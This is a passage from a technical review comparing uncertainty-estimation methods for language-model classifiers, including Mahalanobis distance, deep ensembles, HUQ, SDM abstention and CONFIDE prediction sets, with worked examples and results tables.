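| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance with spectral normalisation | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 |

On paraphrases and sentiment, the ensemble and the normalised distance differed by less than the variation between runs. Distance did better on grammar, most clearly with DeBERTa, where it scored 52.5 against 58.0 for the ensemble and 55.2 for MC dropout (lower is better). Most of the improvement over softmax came from the distance itself, and spectral normalisation added a little.

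The ensemble did much better than distance on names. With DeBERTa, distance scored about the same as plain softmax (5.1 against 5.3, where lower is better), while the ensemble scored 3.2. With ELECTRA, distance did worse than softmax. One likely reason for distance's weak results is that most words in a news text are outside any name, so the shared matrix Σ mainly describes the spread of those words and fits the rarer classes badly. Label agreement in kNN-UE also had trouble with rare labels.

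The set-up may have put the ensemble at a disadvantage in two ways. Vazhentsev and colleagues tuned the normalised distance on held-out data for the same measure they report. They also trained each ensemble member on a random 90 per cent of the data, although Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that resampling made ensembles worse.

The practical differences on paraphrases are small. ELECTRA got 88.4 per cent of the sentence pairs right. If a person corrects the 20 per cent with the highest uncertainty, accuracy rises to:

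| How the pairs are chosen | Accuracy after checking 20% |
|---|---|
| At random | 90.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 94.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance with a training penalty | 95.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.6% |
| MC dropout with a training penalty | 96.0% |

The test set has only about 400 pairs, so the gap between distance and MC dropout is three pairs. When the person checks 40 per cent, distance is slightly ahead of the ensemble, at 98.5 against 98.2 per cent.

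The training penalties in this table don't use distance at prediction time. The MC dropout penalty applies when a model is more confident on a wrong prediction than on a right one. When added to plain softmax, it lowered the risk-coverage area on paraphrases from 22.3 to 14.6, close to the ensemble's 13.0. But it raised the area on grammar from 49.5 to 57.0, so it isn't a dependable substitute.

On paraphrases, the ensemble's advantage over softmax came from averaging the five models' probabilities rather than from measuring their disagreement. When Vazhentsev and colleagues scored each text by the averaged probability, the area was 13.0 (lower is better). When they scored it by how much the probabilities varied, the area was 20.7, hardly better than softmax. The two scores worked equally well on names.

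### When the classes overlap

Class centres are less useful when even people disagree about the labels. A comment that some annotators call toxic and others call harmless may lie in the middle of the training data. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, therefore combined distance with softmax confidence. Their score, HUQ, needs a stored set of examples and works as follows:

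1. Compute the text's Mahalanobis distance and its softmax uncertainty, which is 1 minus the softmax confidence.
2. If the distance is below a threshold, treat the text as familiar. Otherwise go to step 5.
3. If a familiar text has a very high softmax uncertainty, treat it as ambiguous. Its score is the rank of that uncertainty among all stored examples.
4. If a familiar text is not ambiguous, its score is the rank of its softmax uncertainty among the familiar stored examples only.
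5. If the text is not familiar, rank it among all stored examples by distance and by softmax uncertainty, and take a weighted average of the two ranks. The weight on softmax is α.

Ranks make distances and probabilities comparable even though their scales differ. Suppose there are 1,000 stored reviews, of which 150 count as familiar, and α is 0.5. A clear film review ranks 40th among the familiar ones, so it scores 40. An ironic film review is also familiar, but its softmax uncertainty ranks 970th of 1,000, so it scores 970. A restaurant review ranks 950th by distance and 100th by softmax uncertainty, so it scores 0.5 × 950 + 0.5 × 100 = 525.

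The averaging in step 5 makes sense because a model can be right about unfamiliar texts too. It also lets high confidence partly cancel a warning from distance, as with the restaurant review.

Vazhentsev and colleagues chose α and the two thresholds on held-out data. Of the three, α mattered by far the most in the settings they plot. On three of the eight datasets, the threshold for familiar texts was zero, so HUQ just averaged the two ranks. HUQ produces a rank rather than a probability, which may explain its weak calibration in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*.

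These are the risk-coverage areas for ELECTRA, with lower values again better:

| Task | Softmax | Mahalanobis | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ParaDetox) | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Hate speech, mostly veiled (ToxiGen) | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 112 | 101 | 95 |
| Tweets that annotators disagreed about | 887 | 913 | 878 |
| Hate speech, mostly veiled (ImplicitHate) | 380 | 386 | 386 |
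| Topics of newsgroup posts | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| Film reviews on a five-point scale | 446 | 459 | 434 |
| Amazon reviews, one to five stars | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

Distance alone did worse than softmax on five of the eight tasks, and on Amazon reviews its area was a third larger. A typical mistake on Amazon reviews is probably giving four stars to a three-star review, and such a review isn't unusual in any way that distance could detect. HUQ mostly avoids this failure because it can rely on softmax instead. For Amazon reviews, α was 0.9 in the plotted run.

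HUQ improves most clearly on newsgroup topics, where its area is about 12 per cent smaller than that of either score alone. Several of its other gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested a deep ensemble of five models. HUQ beat the ensemble on ParaDetox, newsgroup topics and the five-point film reviews, but the ensemble was the only method that clearly beat softmax on ImplicitHate and Amazon reviews.

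To explain why HUQ didn't help on some tasks, they trained a simple classifier to tell training texts from test texts by their representations. The classifier did best on Amazon reviews, Jigsaw and ImplicitHate, where HUQ had improved little or not at all on the better of softmax and a related density score. They conclude that errors on such tasks come mainly from unfamiliar texts, which distance already handles well. The Amazon results contradict this, because distance should then have beaten softmax there, but it lost badly. The training and test data do differ, but that difference evidently doesn't cause most of the errors.

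### Using neighbours when training data are scarce

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, also separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, but they use actual neighbours. Each neighbour's label gets a weight that shrinks with its distance. With two classes, the weighted share of positive labels is η, an estimate of the chance that the text is positive. Two quantities follow from it:

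label ambiguity = the smaller of η and 1 − η

unfamiliarity = 2 × √(2/π) × τ, where τ² = C × η(1 − η) / (N × p)

N is the number of training examples, p is the density of training data around the text, and C is a constant that depends on the weighting. Label ambiguity is the error rate that even an ideal classifier would have if η were exactly right. The quantity τ measures how far η may be from the truth, like the margin of error in an opinion poll, and it grows when few training examples are nearby.

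In this example, a film review has η = 0.8, C is 1, and N × p stands for the number of training reviews close by. With 100 of them, τ is √(0.16/100) = 0.04. Label ambiguity is 0.20 and unfamiliarity is 0.06, for a total of 0.26. With only 4 reviews close by, τ is 0.2 and unfamiliarity rises to 0.32, while label ambiguity stays at 0.20. More labelled reviews would help in the second case but would make little difference in the first.

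If every neighbour is positive, η is 1, so η(1 − η) and the unfamiliarity are both zero, however far away the neighbours are. Software that uses the formula needs a safeguard against this, such as keeping η strictly between 0 and 1.

Kotelevskii and colleagues tested the score on small samples of the paraphrase, grammar and sentiment data, again with ELECTRA. On grammar it did at least as well as softmax at every sample size, about as well as MC dropout, and better than the other methods that need little compute. One of these, *DDU*, fits a centre and a separate spread to each class, and it did much worse than softmax with 1 per cent of the grammar data. On paraphrases the neighbour score only matched softmax. On sentiment it beat softmax and MC dropout with very few examples, but nearly all the methods performed alike once they had 1.5 per cent of the data.

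Fitted centres struggle here because they require estimating a large spread matrix, which a neighbour search doesn't need. For vectors of 768 numbers, the matrix has almost 300,000 different entries, and one per cent of the grammar data is only about 86 sentences. The distance formula uses the inverse of the matrix, but a matrix estimated from 86 sentences can't be inverted without some correction.

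The neighbour score also detected unfamiliar texts better than MC dropout on all three test collections, and better than DDU on two. Kotelevskii and colleagues present the text results as curves and don't discuss how a deep ensemble performed on the texts, so these results are mainly evidence that neighbours work better than fitted centres when labels are scarce.

Ulmer and colleagues also studied scarce data, training models on samples of different sizes in English, Danish and Finnish. Pre-trained language models and ensembles gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but the estimates sometimes got worse with more training data. The ensemble consisted of LSTMs, an older kind of network, while the density scores used the pre-trained model BERT, so the study can't show whether an ensemble or a density score is better for the same model. They also found that total uncertainty mostly followed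 data uncertainty, which helps explain why a score that measures only unfamiliarity can miss so many errors.

### Unfamiliar texts are easier to find than errors

Distance scores outperform ensembles by the widest margin in models that write text. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) tested whether uncertainty scores could detect inputs from a different source than the training data in translation, summarisation and question answering. These models don't sort inputs into classes, so the distance score uses a single centre fitted to all training inputs. A text's representation is the average of its tokens' vectors in the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input.

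The table gives AUROCs in per cent, where 50 is chance. The ensemble column is based on one of many ways to turn five models' outputs into a score.

| Training task | Unfamiliar input | Single model's confidence | Ensemble | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | French sentences | 37 | 36 | 92 |
| English to German | Reddit comments | 67 | 65 | 75 |
| English to Russian | French sentences | 87 | 88 | 74 |
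| English to Russian | Reddit comments | 79 | 78 | 72 |
| Summarising film reviews | BBC news | 23 | 19 | 100 |
| Writing subject lines for emails | Film reviews | 68 | 66 | 99 |

An AUROC of 36 means that the ensemble usually gave French sentences lower uncertainty scores than English ones. The paper's examples show that this happened because the English-to-German model often copied French quotations unchanged, with very high confidence. An ensemble can't correct this if all its members have learned to do the same. The best of more than a dozen versions of the ensemble score reached 86 in this case, still below the distance score, and an engineer would have to know in advance which version to choose.

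In question answering, the repeated-sampling scores did even worse. When a mostly English-language model received questions in Russian, one of these scores had an AUROC of 2 per cent, while distance had 100 per cent. Reversing that score would have given 98 per cent, but nobody could have known to reverse it without examples of Russian questions.

English-to-Russian translation is the exception. On French sentences, distance scored 74 against the ensemble's 88, a considerable gap, though Vazhentsev and colleagues describe distance as only slightly worse there. A plain average of one model's confidence did almost as well as the ensemble with a fraction of the computation.

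These tests are easier than finding errors because the inputs differ in language, topic or style, all of which affect the representation. A score can be used to identify a French sentence even if it doesn't measure whether the translation is good. Finding errors among ordinary English sentences requires separating inputs that come from the same source and look much alike.

Detecting text from an unfamiliar source is useful only if the model translates that text worse. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation's similarity to a human one from 0 to 100. The English-to-German model scored 30.9 on familiar text and 11.0 on Reddit comments, so flagging those comments would catch many bad translations. The English-to-Russian model's score dropped less, from 31.0 to 24.4, so even a perfect detector of Reddit comments would reject many translations about as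 good as the usual ones.

### What each method costs

The table compares the methods for a classifier the size of ELECTRA, with 110 million parameters of 4 bytes each, vectors of 768 numbers and 25,000 training texts:

| Method | Compares a text with | Models trained | Runs per text | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | nothing | 1 | 1 | none |
| Mahalanobis distance | fitted centres | 1 | 1 | about 2 MB |
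| HUQ with Mahalanobis distance | fitted centres | 1 | 1 | about 2 MB |
| kNN-UE | actual neighbours | 1 | 1 and a search | 77 MB |
| Kotelevskii and colleagues' score | actual neighbours | 1 | 1 and a search | 77 MB |
| MC dropout | nothing | 1 | 20 | none |
| Deep ensemble | nothing | 5 | 5 | about 1,760 MB |

In the study of ambiguous tasks, Vazhentsev and colleagues needed 78 seconds to classify the Amazon test reviews with plain softmax, 82 with HUQ and 389 with the ensemble. They report that HUQ adds less than 5 per cent to the running time, but they measured increases of 3 to 7 per cent on most datasets and 19 per cent on newsgroup posts, probably because that task requires measuring distances to 20 centres.

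The gap is wider for translation. Scoring one test set took 152 seconds with Mahalanobis distance and 9,533 seconds with the ensemble. Much of this difference comes from generating several candidate translations for each sentence, which the distance score doesn't need. A single model that generated the candidates took 834 seconds.

For an ordinary classifier with clearly separated classes, these results give little reason to train an ensemble of five models. An ensemble is easier to justify for finding names in text, or for a task like predicting Amazon star ratings, where most errors are on examples that could plausibly belong to either of two neighbouring classes. Since HUQ takes so little compute, an engineer can test it on held-out data first and train an ensemble only if HUQ doesn't beat softmax.

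Overlapping teams of researchers carried out nearly all of these comparisons and also invented several of the winning scores, which is a reason for caution. The same caution applies to a more recent comparison. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) tested Mahalanobis distance, DDU, the neighbour score of Kotelevskii and colleagues, MC dropout and HUQ on tasks such as predicting a patient's death from written records, and introduced a revised hybrid, HUQ-2. It did not test a deep ensemble, so its results do not show whether HUQ-2 would beat one on the tasks where HUQ did not.

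## An output layer that abstains far from the training data: Similarity-Distance-Magnitude

kNN-UE adds a distance term to a label term, so agreeing neighbours can keep the confidence up however far away they are. HUQ lets high softmax confidence partly offset a large distance. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) introduced an output layer that allows neither. If a text is farther from the training data than every example used for calibration, its confidence falls to an even split between the classes.

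Schmaltz founded Reexpress AI, which develops the method. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2026) describes the current version (SDM), which has a simpler rule for when to abstain.

### A run of neighbours, a rank and the logits

The language model stays frozen. For each text, Schmaltz takes the vectors from the model's last layer and joins the final token's vector to the average over all tokens. A small trained network, the *adaptor*, turns the result into 1,000 numbers that represent the text, then computes logits from them. These logits replace the language model's own, so the adaptor makes the prediction.

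The confidence depends on three quantities:

- *Similarity*, q, is the length of an unbroken run. Starting from the nearest training example and moving outwards, it counts examples that have the predicted label and that the adaptor also labels correctly. The count stops at the first exception.
- *Distance*, d, is a rank between 0 and 1. It is the share of calibration examples that lie farther from their nearest training example than the new text does. Schmaltz computes this share for each class and uses the lowest.
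- *Magnitude* is the adaptor's logits, z.

Suppose the adaptor predicts that a film review is positive. The ten nearest training reviews are positive and the adaptor classifies them all correctly, but the eleventh is negative. Then q is 10, even if the next hundred are positive. If 60 per cent of the positive calibration reviews and 50 per cent of the negative ones are farther from their nearest training example than this review is from its own, d is 0.5, the smaller of the two shares.

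The run, q, is a much stricter measure than label agreement because the first mismatch ends it. If an annotator mislabelled the closest of 32 neighbours and the other 31 match the prediction, label agreement is 0.97 but q is 0. The trust score removes such outliers in advance, but SDM has no comparable step.

Ordinary softmax raises e to each logit. SDM replaces e with 2 + q and multiplies each logit by d:

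confidence = (2 + q)^(d × z of the predicted class) / sum of (2 + q)^(d × z) over all classes

For the review above, with logits (2, 0), the confidence is 12¹ / (12¹ + 12⁰) = 12/13 = 0.92. With no matching neighbours, it would be 2/3 = 0.67. Other values of q and d give:

| Run of matching neighbours | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
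| q = 10 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| q = 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Plain softmax gives 0.88 for these logits, so SDM can raise confidence as well as lower it.

The formula is equivalent to multiplying every logit by d × ln(2 + q) before an ordinary softmax. When d is zero, the multiplier is zero, so the confidence is 0.5 whether the run is 10 or 10,000 and whether the logits are (2, 0) or (20, 0). The run also affects the multiplier less than d does. Lengthening the run from 10 to 100 less than doubles the multiplier, while halving d always halves it. Unlike kNN-UE's multiplier, this one can't be negative, so it never flips the predicted label.

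Using a rank solves the problem that distances have no natural scale, but it also lowers SDM's confidence on familiar text. Ranks are spread roughly evenly, so about half of ordinary film reviews have a d below 0.5 and about a tenth have a d below 0.1. The prediction for a normal review can therefore lose most of its confidence unless the logits are large.

Schmaltz trains the adaptor with the same formula, using the negative logarithm of the true label's probability in base 2 + q as the loss. The first pass through the data uses ordinary softmax, and after every pass the program recomputes q and d for each training example, leaving out the example itself. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is proportional to d, so isolated training examples, which have a small d, hardly affect what the adaptor learns.

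### Finding the high-reliability region

An engineer could simply accept every prediction with an SDM confidence of at least 0.95. Schmaltz adds a further condition, based on a version of the run that shrinks when confidence is low:

adjusted run = the smaller of q and (2 + q)^confidence

The review with q = 10 and a confidence of 0.92 has an adjusted run of 9.9. A review with q = 100 and d = 0.1 has a confidence of 0.72 and an adjusted run of only 27.

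A search on the calibration data then determines which predictions to accept:

1. Compute the adjusted run and the class probabilities of every calibration example.
2. Keep only the examples whose adjusted run is at least some minimum, starting with the smallest value above zero.
3. For each class, take the kept examples that truly belong to it and find the probability that 95 per cent of them reach or exceed for that class. This is the class's threshold.
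4. If every threshold is at least 0.95, stop. Otherwise raise the minimum to the next observed value and repeat from step 2.

The *high-reliability region* consists of inputs whose adjusted run reaches the final minimum and whose confidence reaches the threshold for the predicted class. The system accepts these predictions and abstains on the rest. If no minimum works, it abstains on everything.

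The resulting condition can be very strict. With Phi-3.5, one of the two language models in Schmaltz's tests, the minimum adjusted run for film reviews was 52.2. The adjusted run is never longer than the original run, so a review needs at least 53 matching neighbours in a row to pass, and the review with ten would fail however confident the prediction was.

### What the 95 per cent target covers

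The search is designed to make the accepted predictions at least 95 per cent accurate within each true class. For example, if 200 positive calibration reviews have a long enough adjusted run, at least 190 of them will, by construction, have a probability of "positive" at or above the threshold, so the system accepts them with the right label. It might reject the other ten or wrongly accept them as negative, but even if it accepts all ten, it is right on 95 per cent of the 200.

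The same then holds on average for new reviews from the same source, with some error from the limited number of examples. Strictly, this requires calibration data that were not used in training, but Schmaltz also uses the calibration data to choose the best training pass and the best of ten training runs. The resulting bias looks small on film reviews. With Phi-3.5, the rule accepts 69 per cent of the calibration reviews and 68 per cent of the test reviews, and 99 per cent of the accepted reviews in each set are classified correctly.

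Accuracy within each true class can be high even if most accepted "positive" labels are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 accepted texts are positive and the system gets 5 per cent of each class wrong. It would label about 50 negative texts positive, along with nine or ten positive ones, so only about 16 per cent of its "positive" labels would be right. Requiring a confidence of 0.95 should make this less likely, but Schmaltz supports that claim with experiments, not a proof.

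The guarantee doesn't cover texts from a new source. Schmaltz argues that the new source may contain many more texts far from the training data, but that the rule rejects these, so the accuracy of the accepted texts doesn't suffer. This holds if an accepted social media post is as easy to label as an accepted film review, but not if people now label the same kind of text differently or if the adaptor places unfamiliar texts among familiar ones. Schmaltz acknowledges that no method stays calibrated under every shift.

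For practical use, Schmaltz recommends a more cautious version that subtracts a margin of error from d:

margin = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2n))

Each class has some number of calibration examples whose adjusted run is no longer than the new text's, and n is the smallest of these numbers. With n = 200, the margin is 0.10, which lowers the review's d from 0.5 to 0.40 and its confidence from 0.92 to 0.88. The main experiments use the version without this margin, so the recommended version, which includes it, would abstain even more often.

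### Film reviews, posts and statements

Schmaltz tested the method on two open models, Mixtral 8x7B (47 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion), which date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current models. For sentiment classification, Schmaltz used 18,000 IMDb reviews for training and calibration, then tested on 1,583 more reviews and 4,750 social media posts, half of them positive.

The other task was to judge whether a statement is true. The 6,000 training and calibration statements came from templates filled in from a knowledge base. A language model wrote the 245 test statements as continuations of true statements, and people checked them. The test statements look as simple as the training statements, so a person might not notice the shift, but classifiers do worse on them.

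The comparison includes softmax and temperature scaling, which accept a prediction when its confidence is at least 0.95. A conformal method called APS produces a set of plausible labels for each text and accepts a prediction when the set contains only one label. Schmaltz applied these three methods to the language model's own answers and to an adaptor of the same size as SDM's, trained in the ordinary way. A *Bayesian last layer* learns a range of plausible values for each output-layer weight instead of a single value.

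For Phi-3.5, each cell gives the percentage of texts accepted, followed by the percentage of those that were right:

| Method | Film reviews | Posts | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98 / 93 | 96 / 78 | 97 / 84 |
| Temperature scaling | 90 / 95 | 79 / 84 | 76 / 88 |
| Conformal (APS) | 89 / 96 | 77 / 85 | 50 / 89 |
| Adaptor, softmax | 84 / 99 | 9 / 85 | 41 / 87 |
| Adaptor, temperature scaling | 83 / 99 | 7 / 87 | 36 / 88 |
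| Adaptor, conformal (APS) | 90 / 98 | 32 / 68 | 52 / 79 |
| Bayesian last layer | 82 / 99 | 7 / 94 | 38 / 88 |
| SDM rule | 68 / 99 | 1 / 100 | 12 / 100 |

Plain softmax accepts nearly all the posts and is wrong on more than a fifth of those it accepts. Part of the problem may be the prompt, which describes every text, including the posts, as a film review. The SDM rule accepts about 1 per cent of the posts, a few dozen, and is right on all of them.

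The perfect score on statements is based on about 29 accepted statements. A rule with a true accuracy of 90 per cent would get all 29 right about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but does not establish that the rule meets its target of 95 per cent. All the accepted statements were true, so the test provides no evidence about accepted predictions of "false".

The Bayesian layer shows why accuracy within each class matters. It was right on 88 per cent of the statements it accepted, but on only 35 per cent of the false ones among them, most of which it labelled true with high confidence.

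Mixtral gave similar results, except on statements:

| Method | Film reviews | Posts | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100 / 93 | 99 / 68 | 100 / 73 |
| Temperature scaling | 98 / 94 | 90 / 71 | 93 / 75 |
| Conformal (APS) | 96 / 95 | 77 / 77 | 34 / 90 |
| Adaptor, softmax | 87 / 99 | 10 / 87 | 42 / 89 |
| Bayesian last layer | 87 / 99 | 12 / 96 | 35 / 94 |
| SDM rule | 74 / 99 | 2 / 95 | 0 / – |

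At a target of 0.95, the search found no high-reliability region for Mixtral on statements, so the system rejected all 245. Schmaltz had to lower the target to 0.94 to make the system usable. It then accepted 19 per cent, and 96 per cent of those were right. Only 8 of the 10 accepted predictions of "false" were correct, which is below the target, though ten predictions are too few to conclude much from.

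Another version of the Bayesian layer did better than SDM on posts with Mixtral, accepting about 19 per cent of them and getting 97 per cent of those right. But with Phi-3.5 it accepted over 40 per cent of the posts and got only 68 per cent of those right. The SDM rule was more consistent, with overall accuracy at or above the target wherever it accepted anything. Its accuracy on negative posts with Mixtral was slightly below the target, at 94.87 per cent (which fits 37 out of 39).

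These results come from the method's developer, who reports one selected adaptor for each model and task. They don't show how much the accepted share would vary between training runs. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### What the distance adds

The trained adaptor alone accounts for much of the abstention on posts. With ordinary softmax and no distances, it reduces the accepted share from 96 to 9 per cent for Phi-3.5, but it still gets 15 per cent of the accepted posts wrong, about 64 errors.

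To isolate the effect of q and d, Schmaltz also took the SDM adaptor for Phi-3.5 and left parts of the formula out. The predictions are the same in every row, and only the confidence changes:

| Score | Film reviews | Posts | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, without q or d | 96 / 97 | 87 / 91 | 65 / 86 |
| d only | 54 / 99 | under 1 / 100 | 3 / 100 |
| q and d | 81 / 99 | 2 / 99 | 16 / 97 |
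| q and d, with the high-reliability rule | 68 / 99 | 1 / 100 | 12 / 100 |

Distance is clearly responsible for the abstentions on posts. Adding d to this adaptor's softmax reduces the accepted share from 87 per cent to under 1 per cent. On film reviews, d alone rejects nearly half, as expected of a rank that is low for many familiar texts. Adding the run of matching neighbours means most of those reviews are accepted again. The final rule then rejects some of them without visibly improving accuracy. The final rule is easier to justify on statements, where accuracy rises from 97 to 100 per cent, although the difference is a single error.

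It is less clear that distance ranks errors better than the logits do. All the scores use the same cutoff of 0.95, so anything that shrinks the logits will lower the share of posts accepted and usually raise accuracy on the accepted posts. A stricter softmax cutoff might also select 2 per cent of posts on which the adaptor is 99 per cent right. Comparing the scores at equal shares of accepted posts would show which ranks errors better.

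The closest available comparison is between three methods that accept similar shares of film reviews. For Phi-3.5, the ordinary adaptor accepts 84 per cent, the Bayesian layer 82 and SDM without the final rule 81. On posts, they accept 9, 7 and 2 per cent respectively, with accuracies of 85, 94 and 99 per cent. Distance therefore seems to make the system respond more strongly to unfamiliar text, although the three methods use separately trained networks, which could explain some of the difference.

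Training could make a large difference to an adaptor's accuracy. When the system accepts every prediction, the SDM adaptor for Phi-3.5 is right on 88 per cent of posts, compared with 59 per cent for the ordinary adaptor and 76 per cent for the language model's own answers. Giving isolated examples less influence during training may have helped. But with Mixtral the gain over the ordinary adaptor is only 7 points, and on film reviews with their words in random order, the SDM adaptor for Phi-3.5 is right on 66 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the ordinary one.

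Schmaltz also searched for neighbours among the language model's own vectors, without compressing them with the adaptor. The accepted predictions still met the accuracy target, but the system accepted fewer texts on most datasets and each search took more computation. The learned representation therefore affects how many predictions the system accepts but doesn't seem to affect their reliability.

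### Whether rejecting nearly everything is a success

A system that rejects every text accepts no wrong predictions, so it automatically meets the 95 per cent target. Schmaltz acknowledges this and prefers, among systems that meet the target, the one that rejects the fewest texts. By that standard, SDM passes on posts and statements, while most of the alternatives fail.

The SDM adaptor for Phi-3.5 labels 88 per cent of posts correctly, but the SDM rule rejects nearly all the posts. For every 100 posts, ordinary softmax on the same adaptor would send 13 to a person to check and let about 8 errors through. The SDM rule would send 99 and let almost none through. The extra 86 checks prevent about 8 errors, or one for every 11 checks, which is worthwhile for medical records but not for sorting comments about a new phone.

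An engineer usually can't do this calculation in advance, because it requires labels for the new source. Plain Mixtral got only 67 per cent of the same posts right, and its confidence didn't reveal the problem. When the accuracy on a new source is unknown and errors would be serious, rejecting nearly everything is a reasonable way to start. So many rejections are a sign that the engineer should collect some labels, which may show that a less cautious rule is good enough.

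The results on film reviews with shuffled words are harder to judge. Using softmax, the ordinary adaptor for Phi-3.5 accepts a quarter of these reviews and classifies 97 per cent of those correctly, presumably because words like "dreadful" reveal the sentiment in any order. The SDM rule accepts fewer than 1 per cent of the reviews. SDM is therefore far better at detecting unfamiliar text, but it rejects hundreds of easy cases with no benefit for finding errors.

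The preprint *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) describes nested regions that can be used to sort the rejected texts. After finding the region for the highest accuracy target, the program removes the calibration examples inside it and repeats the search with successively lower targets. A post that fails at 0.95 might then qualify at 0.90, so an editor would know which rejected posts to leave until last. The same limits apply to these lower regions under distribution shift.

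An engineer can also add people's corrections to the reference set. If the engineer adds a few hundred labelled posts, similar posts will have closer neighbours and may have longer runs, while the adaptor and its predictions stay the same. Schmaltz suggests this as a benefit of the method. The thresholds would still come from film reviews, so the engineer should set them again using labelled posts outside the reference set.

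Another option, which takes more computation, is to improve the language model itself. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Language Models* (Schmaltz, 2025) uses the SDM layer while fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, and generates difficult wrong examples for the model during training. Schmaltz reports fewer abstentions with the resulting model than with strong models fine-tuned conventionally.

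## Prediction sets from neighbour distances: CONFIDE

An SDM system abstains when the training data give too little support for a prediction, whereas *CONFIDE* outputs a set of labels. The set might be {positive} for a clear film review and {positive, negative} for an ironic one, so an editor knows which reviews to read. Vellore and Jha (2026) developed CONFIDE in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* by adapting an earlier method to language models. *CONFINE* (Huang, Lala and Jha, 2024) tested that earlier method mostly on images.

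### From distances to labels

CONFIDE works with a model that has already been through fine-tuning:

1. Choose a layer and take each text's representation from it. This can be the marker token's vector, or the vectors of all tokens joined end to end.
2. Build the reference set from the training examples that the model labels correctly, and sort them by class.
3. For a new text and a candidate label, find the k nearest examples with that label and the k nearest with any other label. Then compute

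   ratio = average distance to neighbours with the candidate label / average distance to neighbours with other labels

4. Compute the same ratio for every calibration example, using its true label.
5. Rank the new text's ratio among the calibration ratios to get a conformal p-value for the candidate label.
6. Repeat for every label, and output all labels whose p-value is above a threshold ε.

The ratio is the trust score upside down, so a low value is good. Take two film reviews, 99 calibration reviews and a threshold of 0.05:

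| | Clear review | Ironic review |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to positive neighbours | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average distance to negative neighbours | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Ratio for "positive" | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Calibration ratios at least as large | 59 | 11 |
| p-value for "positive" | 60/100 = 0.60 | 12/100 = 0.12 |
| Ratio for "negative" | 4.00 | 1.10 |
| Calibration ratios at least as large | 0 | 7 |
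| p-value for "negative" | 1/100 = 0.01 | 8/100 = 0.08 |
| Set | {positive} | {positive, negative} |

Raising ε to 0.10 would reduce the ironic review's set to {positive}, and raising it to 0.15 would leave the set empty.

*Coverage* is the share of sets that contain the true label. If new reviews come from the same source as the calibration reviews, coverage is at least 1 − ε on average, which is 95 per cent here. Like the trust score, the ratio can be the same whether the neighbours are all close or all far away.

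CONFIDE removes the model's mistakes from the reference set but keeps them in the calibration set, because the calibration examples have to resemble new texts, some of which the model will get wrong. Suppose the model mislabels 100 of 1,000 new reviews, and these have the highest ratios for their true labels. If the threshold had been calibrated only on reviews the model labelled correctly, it would exclude the true label for all 100 mistakes and for the worst 5 per cent of the other 900, which is 45 reviews. The prediction sets would then miss the true label 14.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. Filtering the reference set doesn't cause this problem, because calibration examples and new texts are compared with the same reference examples.

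### Correct efficiency

A method can reach full coverage by always listing every label, so researchers also need to measure how informative the sets are. Vellore and Jha use *correct efficiency*, which Huang and colleagues defined as the share of sets that contain only the true label. If 100 reviews produce 85 sets with only the right label, 5 with only the wrong one and 10 with both, correct efficiency is 85 per cent and coverage is 95 per cent.

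Vellore and Jha print a different formula, based on the average size of the sets that contain the true label. With two labels, its value can't exceed 0.5, but their tables include values above 0.9 for two-label tasks, so the tables must use the older definition.

They tested four models, from BERT-tiny (2 layers and 4 million parameters) to RoBERTa-large (24 layers and 355 million), on tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. They compared CONFIDE with conformal sets based on softmax scores. These are results for RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers, in per cent:

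| Task | Model's accuracy | CONFIDE's accuracy | Correct efficiency, softmax sets | Correct efficiency, CONFIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (CoLA) | 84.1 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 88.2 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.7 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 93.2 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 72.2 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
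| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 80.9 | 80.9 | 76.5 | 80.9 |
| Entailment, three labels (CB) | 67.9 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 75.0 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 74.7 | 43.0 | 74.7 | 42.9 |

CONFIDE's accuracy here is how often the label with the highest p-value is correct. Apart from MultiRC, the gains are modest. TensorFlow's catalogue of the GLUE data lists 408 validation pairs for MRPC, so the rise in correct efficiency from 86.3 to 88.5 per cent amounts to nine pairs, and the rise in accuracy to one.

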